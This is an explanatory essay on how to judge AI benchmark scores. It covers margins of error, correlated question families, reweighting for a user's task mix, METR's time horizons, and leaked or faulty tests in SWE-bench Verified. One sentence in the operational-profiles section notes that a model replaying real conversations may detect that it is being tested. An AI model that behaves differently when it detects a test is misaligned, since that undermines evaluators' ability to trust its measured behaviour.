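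Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions covered contested concepts such as harmlessness. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just over half the papers (53.4%) gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid, but use it to show how the claim attached to a benchmark can change. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems, and its makers described it as useful for probing informal reasoning. A high score supports a claim about school arithmetic much better than one about logical reasoning, since a model might also fail or succeed because of how well it reads or calculates.

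These percentages are less precise than they look. Two reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference, including some that developers use heavily. Still, moderate disagreement between reviewers is unlikely to explain a figure as low as 16.0%.

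### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

A margin of error is useful only if the reader knows which quantity it applies to. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft guide that begins with defining the objective of an evaluation. A more technical NIST document, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as one. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's success rate on the fixed questions of a benchmark. *Generalised accuracy* is its expected success rate on all the potential questions similar to those in the benchmark. The best estimate may well be the same for both, say 88%, but the uncertainty differs.

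Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows where the uncertainty comes from. A score can vary because the testers might have chosen other questions, and because a model may answer the same question differently on another attempt. Let B be the variance between questions, meaning how much the model's success rate differs from one question to the next. Let W be the average variance within a question, from one attempt to the next. With n independently drawn questions and K attempts at each, the variance of the score as an estimate of generalised accuracy is

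(B + W/K) / n.

For benchmark accuracy, the questions cannot change, so B drops out:

W / (nK).

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the score.

Suppose first that the assistant always gives the same answer to a given question. Then W is 0. Another run of the test would produce the same 880 correct answers, so benchmark accuracy is 88% with no sampling error. As an estimate of accuracy on similar questions, the score has a variance of 0.88 × 0.12 / 1,000, which gives a margin of 2.0 points. If the testers kept drawing new sets of 1,000 questions and calculating an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the generalised accuracy.

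Now suppose that the assistant's answers vary. It always gets 820 of the questions right, gets 120 right half the time, and never gets the other 60 right. It still averages 88%. W is 0.12 × 0.25 = 0.03, and B is 0.0756. The margins are now:

| Attempts per question | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.1 points | ±2.0 points |
| 10 | ±0.3 points | ±1.7 points |
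| 100 | ±0.1 points | ±1.7 points |

More attempts per question can make the estimate of accuracy on the benchmark's own questions as precise as needed, but they soon stop improving the estimate for similar questions. Only more questions can get the margin on that second estimate much below 1.7 points. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) examines repeated attempts because benchmarks typically have a fixed number of questions, and it warns that a score from one attempt per question has a large variance.

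Miller advises against turning off the randomness with which a model chooses its words to get rid of W, because this changes the model under test and can move the variance from W to B. In his example, a model takes a true-or-false test on which its chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With randomness on, B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. With randomness off, the model always gives its likelier answer, so W falls to 0 but B rises to 1/4. The total for a single attempt is 1/4 in both cases, but with randomness off, further attempts can no longer reduce it.

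The usual formula, the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions, gives a valid interval for generalised accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, explains that the same formula gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy, because that interval includes uncertainty about the choice of questions when the claim is only about the questions in the benchmark.

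### Small benchmarks and close comparisons

With 1,000 questions, the normal approximation behind the factor of 1.96 works well. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn against using it with fewer than a few hundred. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. An assistant that gets 22 of 25 questions right also scores 88%, but the usual formula gives an interval from 75% to 101%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval cannot go above 100%, and here it runs from 70% to 96%. The usual formula fails at a perfect score, where it gives a margin of zero however short the test was.

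Whether two models differ significantly can also depend on which of the two kinds of accuracy is compared. In its results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. For example, the original assistant in the earlier table scored 88% on the test and its rival scored 87%. If their answers are fixed, the original is certainly better on these 1,000 questions.

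For similar questions, Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, since the same questions tend to be hard for both. The original got 40 more routine questions right than the rival but 30 fewer hard ones, so their results differed on at least 70 questions. Even if they differed on no others, the 95% interval for the original's lead runs from −0.6 to +2.6 points. This includes zero, so the test does not establish which assistant is better on questions of this kind. More disagreements would widen the interval.

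### NIST's mixed model

Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond, on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, and on Global-MMLU Lite, which has questions in many languages. They compared the methods above with a *generalised linear mixed model*, a kind of statistical model that is common in other fields but that few AI evaluators use. In its simplest form, such a model gives every language model an ability and every question a difficulty:

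log odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty.

Log odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A language model with an ability of 1 has log odds of 1 on a question of difficulty 0, which is a 73% chance of success, and log odds of −1 on a question of difficulty 2, which is a 27% chance. The statistician treats the difficulties in the benchmark as draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width. Generalised accuracy is the average chance of success over that curve, including difficulties that no question in the benchmark has.

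On GPQA-Diamond, this approach gave about the same estimates of generalised accuracy as the simpler methods, but with narrower intervals. NIST says that the extra precision depends on extra assumptions and on a statistical model that fits the data well. The simplest version assumes that question difficulties follow a bell curve, that answers are independent given ability and difficulty, and that a more able AI model has better odds on every question. The two assistants violate the last assumption because the original does better on routine questions and the rival on hard ones, so no single number for ability can describe both. A statistician could add a term for the type of question, but would have to notice the problem first. Mixed models offer some ways to check their assumptions, which NIST counts in their favour.

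The mixed model also showed that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to the difficulty for the models. This is a problem for anyone who sorts questions into "routine" and "hard" by human judgement and expects a model's success rates to follow.

On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged about 83% on both a task about reading small tables and a task about spotting invalid arguments. Some table questions were much harder than others, while the invalid-argument questions were more alike in difficulty. The models also answered the table questions more consistently from one attempt to the next. Repeated attempts can therefore do more to make the invalid-argument score precise, while writing new questions makes more sense for the table score.

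### Questions that come in families

The formulas so far assume that each question is a separate draw. Many benchmarks have several questions about the same passage, several versions of the same problem, or several tasks from the same software project. A model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get more than one of its questions wrong, so the second question adds less information than the first. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent questions that would carry as much information as the related ones. For families of m questions each, with a correlation of ρ between results in the same family,

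effective sample size = number of questions / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Suppose the assistant's 1,000 questions form 100 families of 10, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family. The divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the effective sample size is 1,000 / 1.9, or about 526, and the margin for similar questions grows from 2.0 to 2.8 points.

The correlation between results on questions from the same source differs widely between benchmarks. Qiu (2026) measured it on two in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. GSM-Symbolic turns school maths problems into templates and changes the details to make new versions. Success rates on versions of the same template had a correlation of about 0.74. With 100 problems from 100 templates, a small maths model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across random selections. With 10 versions of each of 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2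 points, but the ordinary 95% interval stayed about as wide and contained the true score only 51% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from twelve software projects, the correlation between tasks from the same project was only about 0.04.

The table applies a range of correlations to the assistant's 100 families. The last column is for a narrower claim, about new questions from the same families.

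| Correlation within a family | Effective sample size | Margin for new families | Margin for the same families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | ±2.0 points | ±2.0 points |
| 0.04 | 735 | ±2.3 points | ±2.0 points |
| 0.1 | 526 | ±2.8 points | ±1.9 points |
| 0.74 | 131 | ±5.6 points | ±1.0 points |
| 1 | 100 | ±6.4 points | ±0.0 points |

At a correlation of 0.74, the same score has a margin of error of one point for new versions of familiar problems and less than six points for unfamiliar ones. Qiu averaged over 16 attempts per problem, and single answers would correlate less. Both margins are correct, but a reader who confuses them will badly misjudge how precise the score is.

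Testers who already have their results can estimate the effect of families with clustered standard errors. Miller did this for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and got a standard error three times the ordinary one. This method works poorly when there are only a few families, because it is hard to tell from a few passages how much passages differ. When Qiu resampled whole templates from a set of only ten, the intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. Widening the ordinary intervals with a correlation estimated beforehand from other questions raised this to at least 93%, though it fell short for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

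Not every group of similar questions is a family in this sense. Qiu sorted the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, by subject and level, and the formula predicted the spread well when whole groups entered or left the test at random. But the problem disappeared when Qiu kept the same mix of subjects and levels in every draw. If a claim about the assistant covers only questions in the test's exact mix of routine and hard ones, the mix does not vary by chance, and the margin falls from 2.0 to 1.8 points. A claim about another mix needs a different calculation.

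### Can a hand-picked benchmark be a sample of anything?

Any margin of error meant to cover similar questions assumes that the benchmark's questions came from a larger population. Miller asks readers to suppose that testers drew them at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. Yet Bean and colleagues found random sampling in only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed, often alongside other methods. Between 27% and 39% of the benchmarks, depending on how one reads the figures, relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever questions were easy to get.

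Berk and Freedman, in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* (2012), say that inference from convenience samples is risky and that no statistical technique can achieve much without a deep understanding of how the data came about. Bean and colleagues give an example from AIME, a maths competition that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on AIME problems therefore would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models. Adding a thousand more AIME problems would shrink the margin of error but would not make the score more relevant to larger numbers.

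The person who makes the claim has to define the population. NIST leaves this choice to evaluators and asks them to state it, since "similar" questions could be similar in topic, difficulty, format or authorship. This is the reference class problem again, for a set of 1,000 questions instead of a single question. In some cases the definition is clear. If a program generates the questions from templates, the population is everything the program could generate. If testers pick support tickets at random from last year's files, the population is all the tickets in those files. For questions that experts wrote by hand, the most plausible population is what the same experts would write if they followed the same instructions again.

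The re-created ImageNet tested this last kind of definition. The researchers followed the original procedure as closely as they could. ImageNet has roughly 100 test pictures in each of its 1,000 categories, so sampling error should have been a fraction of a percentage point. Scores fell by eleven to fourteen points, far outside any interval the formulas above would have given. This is one benchmark, and from a different field than language models, but it is a strong reason to treat the margin as a minimum when a claim is about the level of a score. The margin accounts only for chance in which questions were drawn, so it misses any change in how the second set was written.

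Testers can run the same check on a smaller scale by asking how somebody would write question 1,001. If there are written instructions, a second team can follow them to write 200 new questions. With fixed answers and no families, the assistant's score on the new questions would usually vary by chance only between about 83% and 93%. A score of 75% would mean the two teams had sampled different populations or the assistant had an advantage on the original questions. If nobody can explain how to write question 1,001, the testers should report 88% as benchmark accuracy, without a margin of error for similar questions.

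## Applying a score to a different mix of tasks

Even if the testers can say exactly how they would write question 1,001, a buyer may plan to ask the assistant different kinds of questions. The assistant scored 88% on the test, but its expected score was 67% for the user whose questions are four-fifths hard. Statisticians call this calculation *reweighting*, or importance weighting. The arithmetic is easy, but the result depends on two premises, and the published score would not reveal if either were false.

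### Weights and premises

To reweight a score, the user gives each answer a weight:

weight = share of that kind of question in use / share of that kind in the test.

A routine question gets a weight of 20% / 80% = 0.25, and a hard one gets 80% / 20% = 4. The reweighted score is the total weight of the right answers divided by the total weight of all the answers:

(760 × 0.25 + 120 × 4) / (800 × 0.25 + 200 × 4) = 670 / 1,000 = 67%.

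The premise of *stable success rates* is that the model does as well on each kind of question in use as it did in the test. The premise of *coverage* is that the test included every kind of question that occurs in use. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) adopt both in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* when they derive a score weighted for deployment. They allow deployment to change only how common each kind of question is. They also rule out deployments with a kind of question that the benchmark lacks, because calculating its weight would require dividing by zero.

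Success rates on each kind of question are unlikely to stay the same when the kinds are broad. If the assistant gets only 50% of this user's hard questions right, instead of 60%, the expected score falls from 67% to 59%. Splitting "hard" into algebra, contract law and so on makes stable rates more plausible, but leaves fewer test questions of each kind. The difficulty labels also have to predict which questions the model gets wrong, and NIST found that the question writers' ratings on GPQA-Diamond did so only weakly. The user can often check the rate directly with little effort. Testing the assistant on 100 of their own hard questions measures its success rate on such questions to within about ten points, which is enough to reveal a serious mismatch.

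### The loss of precision

For a fixed mix of questions, the 88% had a margin of error of 1.8 points. The reweighted score has a much larger one, because it depends mostly on the 200 hard questions:

variance = 0.2² × (0.95 × 0.05) / 800 + 0.8² × (0.60 × 0.40) / 200 ≈ 0.00077.

The margin is 1.96 times the square root of this variance, or about 5.4 points. The hard questions account for more than 99% of the variance. If the testers had split the same total number of questions into 800 hard ones and 200 routine ones, the margin for this user would have been 2.8 points.

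More hard questions cost money, particularly if experts have to grade the answers. Zhang and colleagues reduce the cost by combining a few expert grades with cheap signals for every question, such as another AI model's grade or the model's own stated confidence. They do not trust the cheap signals as grades. They use them only to correct for luck in which questions the experts happened to grade. If experts grade a random fraction π of the questions of one kind, and the signals explain a fraction R² of the variation in correctness, the variance for that kind falls by a factor of

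1 / (1 − (1 − π)R²).

Suppose experts grade 200 of 1,000 hard questions, so π is 0.2. If the signals explain half the variation, the variance falls by a factor of 1.67 and the user's margin shrinks from 5.4 to about 4.2 points. In experiments on eight benchmarks, the method made estimates for single kinds of question 2.7 to 11 times as efficient, but Zhang and colleagues offer only a derivation for the deployment-weighted score. Better grading cannot correct that score if success rates change between the test and the deployment.

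### Operational profiles

John Musa, who worked on telephone systems at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described a version of this idea for software testing in 1993, in *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering*. An *operational profile* lists a system's operations and the probability of each. Musa derived the profile in stages, from the types of customer to the types of user, then to the system's modes, its functions and finally the individual operations. Testers then pick test cases with the same probabilities. The failure rate in testing directly estimates the failure rate in use, so testers don't need to reweight it.

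A firm could build such a profile for the assistant from last month's queries. It can test rare but critical tasks more often than the profile calls for and reweight the results afterwards. However, the firm can't list every request people might type into an assistant, as engineers can list the operations of a telephone exchange, so it has to group requests into kinds and assume that success rates are stable within each. The profile may also change once people learn what the assistant is good at and start giving it harder work. Testers can avoid some of the grouping by replaying real conversations to a new model, a form of simulated deployment, but the model may detect that it is being tested.

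Success rates by kind of task are starting to appear for real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the company's researchers' tasks on their own. They succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to serve models to users. A team whose tasks are 80% monitoring and 10% each of the other two kinds should expect a success rate of 69%. If 80% of its tasks were writing serving code and 10% were each of the other two kinds, it should expect 31%. Both figures assume that the team's tasks of each kind are like OpenAI's, including in length.

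OpenAI also reports that the success rate on tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate could have risen because the agents got better, because people gave them more of the tasks they already did well, or both. The mix of tasks has to stay the same for the rise to measure only the agents' improvement.

### Weights without named kinds

When nobody has sorted the inputs into kinds, a tester can estimate weights from a numerical description of each input, giving more weight to test inputs that resemble many deployment inputs. Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems*, tried this with a system that recognises where a recording was made, such as on a bus or in a park. They treated 1,620 recordings as the whole deployment, picked subsets in several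 ways, and checked whether reweighting a subset recovered the accuracy on all 1,620. This check was possible because they had the correct label for every recording, which a firm deploying such a system would not have.

The results depended on how they picked the subset. When they chose recordings that were as different from one another as possible, the raw accuracy was too low, and the most active of their three weighting methods brought it close to the true figure with 300 labels or fewer. When they took the central recording from each cluster of similar ones, the same method overshot. When they took the recordings that the classifier was least sure about, it corrected nothing. The paper's abstract calls the improvement consistent, which overstates these results.

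The last failure probably happened because success rates were not stable. The classifier is more likely to be wrong on recordings where its confidence is low than on other recordings with similar numerical descriptions, and weights based on those descriptions cannot remove the difference. The same problem is likely when language model testers collect prompts because earlier models did poorly on them.

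### Kinds of question that nobody tested

Suppose that 10% of the user's questions are of a kind that was not in the test, while the other 90% keep their mix of routine and hard. The assistant's expected score on the 90% is still 67%. It might get none of the new kind right, or all of them:

lowest: 0.90 × 67% + 0.10 × 0% = 60.3%

highest: 0.90 × 67% + 0.10 × 100% = 70.3%.

The test supports no narrower range than this, and allowing for the sampling error on the 67% widens it to about 55% to 75%. The gap between the lowest and highest figures always equals the untested share:

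| Share of use that is untested | Lowest expected score | Highest expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 67% |
| 10% | 60.3% | 70.3% |
| 25% | 50.3% | 75.3% |
| 50% | 33.5% | 83.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

In the last row, the test result puts no limit on the score for the different mix of tasks. Suppose two assistants give identical answers to every question the test could contain, but on all other questions one is always right and the other is always wrong. They get the same test score however long the test is, but a user who asks only those other questions should expect 100% from one and 0% from the other.

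Most people would expect an assistant that answers 95% of routine questions correctly to get at least some questions of a new kind right. That expectation is a linking assumption, because it comes from experience of how such models behave and not from the score. Anyone who relies on it should state it so that others can dispute it. The table can help make it specific. If the user needs an expected score of at least 65% and 10% of use is untested, the assistant has to get at least 47% of the new kind right, because 60.3% + 0.10 × 47% = 65%. The user can then collect examples of the new kind and test whether the assistant reaches 47%.

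A reader who knows both mixes but has only the overall score can calculate a similar limit. If no kind of question is more than c times as common in use as in the test, and the success rate on each kind stays the same, the failure rate in use is at most c times the failure rate in the test. The assistant failed on 12% of the test, and hard questions are four times as common in use, so it will fail on at most 48%. Routine questions are a quarter as common, so it will fail on at least 3%. It will therefore get between 52% and 97% right, the same limits the user faced when the testers published only the 88%. The calculation is most useful for a model that rarely fails, since four times a very small failure rate may still be acceptable. It gives no limit when use includes an untested kind of question, because no value of c is then large enough.

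### When the order of models survives

A new mix may move every model's score and still leave the models in the same order. The lead of one model over another is the sum, over kinds of question, of each kind's share times the lead on that kind. If a model is ahead on every kind, no change of mix can put it behind. The original assistant leads its rival by 5 points on routine questions and trails by 15 on hard ones. With a share x of hard questions, its overall lead is

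5 × (1 − x) − 15 × x = 5 − 20x points.

This difference is zero when a quarter of the questions are hard, and on the test a fifth were. If the test had included 260 hard questions among its 1,000, the rival would have come first.

The best-known case of model rankings holding up on a new test set is the re-created ImageNet test, which Benjamin Recht and colleagues published in 2019. Scores fell but the ranking hardly changed, as would happen if the new pictures were harder for all the models in much the same way. Koyejo warns that this result doesn't show rankings will hold if some developers have trained for a benchmark's task more than others. Rankings are also fragile when a benchmark is so easy for current models that their scores bunch together near the top. Koyejo cites a 2026 study which found that close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer separate the leading models.

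In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier test of how much rankings depend on prompt weights, using four benchmarks and 8 to 14 models for each. Models tended to succeed and fail on the same prompts more than chance would explain. When the researchers grouped such prompts and changed the weights to account for the groups, some models moved by as many as five places. On ANLI, a set of tricky questions about whether one statement follows from another, they traced the correlations more to shared weaknesses, such as poor arithmetic, than to similar wording.

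Ailem and colleagues also drew 100,000 sets of weights at random. Scores on three of the benchmarks moved by up to 10%, and the top two models on ANLI changed places in about half of the draws. On CNN/Daily Mail, a news summarisation benchmark, pairs of models almost never changed places. These random weights move a score about as much as a new random sample of questions would. With ANLI's 1,200 prompts and a success rate of 60%, the standard deviation is 1.4 points in both cases. The swaps on ANLI therefore show mainly that the top two models were nearly tied. A real change of use moves weight towards whole kinds of question and can move a score much further, as it did for the user with mostly hard questions.

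### Near ties

Near ties are common at the top of a leaderboard. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) asked how often near-tied models switch order when the questions change but the subjects covered do not. They borrowed *differential item functioning*, or DIF, from educational testing. A question shows DIF if test-takers of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Zheng and Yang's groups were five families of models, including Llama and Qwen.

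For each of five benchmarks, Zheng and Yang kept the half of the questions with the least DIF and weighted them to preserve the original balance of subjects and difficulty. They selected the questions using models from one half of the owners and scored models from the other half, so that no model influenced its own test. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random subsets of the same size and balance. Overall rankings stayed similar, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all comparisons between families reversed. Pairs that had started within one percentage point of each other were much less stable:

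| Benchmark | Near ties reversed, low-DIF questions | Near ties reversed, random questions (median) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, a lead of less than one point predicted which model would score higher on the low-DIF questions hardly better than chance. The effect did not consistently favour any model family. On WinoGrande, choosing questions by DIF made no difference, but the order still reversed in a third of the near ties.

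These percentages don't estimate how often a real change of use would reverse a near tie, because Zheng and Yang deliberately removed the questions on which families differ most. But the study does show that reweighting by subject and difficulty can miss a change in the models' order, since the mix of subjects and the broad levels of difficulty were the same before and after the removal. Success rates weren't stable within such broad categories. A buyer choosing between two models a point apart would do better to compare them on the buyer's own questions, or to choose on price.

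### METR's time horizons

The choice of tasks also affects one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress, the *50% time horizon*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. To estimate it, METR gives the same tasks to people and to models, fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

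Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours and 50 minutes on METR's original suite of tasks, according to AXRP's interview with a METR researcher, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger suite, with 31 long tasks instead of 14, and to new software for running the tests. The same model's horizon rose to 5 hours and 20 minutes, about 10% longer. METR recalculated the horizons of 14 models, and most of the new values lay within the old confidence intervals. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the correction could outweigh the effect of changing the suite.

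Time horizons use task length as a guide to difficulty, but tasks of the same length can differ greatly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user whose two-hour tasks all resembled the first third would find the model completely reliable, while one whose tasks resembled the second third would find it useless. Reweighting the score by task length alone would give both users the same estimate.

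Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

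Coverage became a problem as models improved. In February 2026, METR (2026) called even the larger suite "nearly saturated". When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. If a model succeeds on almost every task, few failures show where its curve crosses 50%, so the estimate depends heavily on the curve's assumed shape. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes the relevant abilities as getting harder to measure.

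The trend in time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examined METR's estimates of how long people take to complete tasks, which usually average only the successful attempts. Taking failures into account raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 320 minutes could be anywhere from about 2 hours 20 minutes to more than 12 hours. Yet the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. However, the post points out that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, and that error would affect the doubling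 time.

Time horizons also vary across fields. METR considered the restriction to software and research tasks an important limitation, and its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other domains, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but their levels differed. METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Its own tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a computer can check, and it found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole. The people who set the human times were also new to the task, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, not to what someone who already knows the project could do.

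The November update includes some tasks that require more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while progress on tasks with checkable answers remained exponential. These two kinds of task are a small sample of work that needs judgement, but a longer horizon on software tasks would not have predicted the models' poor results on either.

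The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart dramatically overestimate the length of research task that AI can complete inside OpenAI and Google. He adds that at an 80% success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's own tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied. Part of the gap may come from the forecasts, since some of them estimate horizons from other benchmark scores instead of measuring them. But OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks in October, five months after METR's suite had become too easy to measure the strongest models reliably. The agents and scoring methods differ, so these figures don't show how much of the difference is due to the tasks. Measuring that would require running the same agent on both sets of tasks and scoring them the same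 way.

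## Checking whether the model has seen the questions before

A firm can count its own queries and correct a score for a different mix of tasks, but it usually cannot look up whether the test's questions were in a model's training data, because most developers of leading models keep that data private.

### What a right answer is worth

Take a question with four choices. A model that can solve it is right 95% of the time. A model that can't solve it has to guess and is right 25% of the time, unless it has memorised the answer, in which case it is also right 95% of the time. If it has memorised a share e of the test, it gets a randomly chosen question right with probability 0.25 + 0.70e. The likelihood ratio of a right answer, for ability against no ability, is then

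0.95 / (0.25 + 0.70e).

| Share of questions memorised | A right answer favours ability by | A wrong answer favours lack of ability by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 to 1 | 15 to 1 |
| A quarter | 2.2 to 1 | 11.5 to 1 |
| Half | 1.6 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| All | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

A low score on a partly leaked test is therefore still good evidence of weakness.

If neither model has seen the questions, the stronger model is about 630,000 times as likely as the weaker one to get ten right answers in a row. If the weaker model has memorised a random half of the questions, the ratio falls to about 99. But a benchmark's questions are often stored in one file, so they tend to enter the training data all together or not at all. If there is an even chance that the weaker model has memorised the entire test, the stronger model is only about twice as likely to get ten right answers in a row, and the ratio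 is no higher for a thousand. The ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the probability of a complete leak, so past a certain point testers learn more by checking for leaks than by adding questions.

### Leaked problems in SWE-bench Verified

In exact leakage, a test question or its answer appears word for word in the training data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect by leaking questions on purpose. After fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) with 15,000 clean examples, a small Qwen model averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. With 10,000 clean examples and three copies of the benchmarks, it averaged 53.3%. That gain is large but far short of the near-perfect recall in the worked case. Fine-tuning with 1.2 million clean examples raised the average more, to 61.2%.

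When test questions leak into the data early in training, their effect on scores can disappear for a while. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), including five copies of a test set in the pretraining data (the large body of text a model learns from first) raised scores only briefly. Later training on tasks brought back an advantage of two to four points in nearly every case.

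SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model gets a report of a bug or missing feature and the code from before the fix, and its solution has to pass tests it cannot see. The projects are public, so the original fixes are too. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because of leaked problems and faulty tests.

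OpenAI looked for leaks by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three models reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 had been given the official fix and might have revealed details of it, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such hints. This is convincing evidence that some problems leaked, but OpenAI doesn't say how many, so nobody can subtract their effect from a score.

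A recall test needs a baseline, because models can guess a lot about well-known software. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time for files in the benchmark and up to 53% of the time for files outside it. Treating the whole 76% as a sign of leaked problems would therefore greatly overstate the leak.

### Faulty tests in the same benchmark

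The faulty tests would have been a problem even if nothing had leaked. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One test, for example, required a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the problem description. In another 26, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

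The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Still, 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed those 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%.

Leaked information can help a model pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that was not explicitly specified in the problem description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the software had gained such a parameter around version 4.1. On a problem like this, a pass is better evidence of prior exposure than of skill, because a skilled model without the information would usually fail. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months.

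Leaks and faulty tests need different remedies. As *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out, a new problem can have weak tests, and a problem with good tests can have a leaked solution. OpenAI, for example, recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement after finding fewer leaks there and no model that could recite a complete fix. When the best models' pass rate then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, OpenAI audited that benchmark too. Its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

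If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these have tests so lax that an incomplete solution passes. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered a detail that the description omits.

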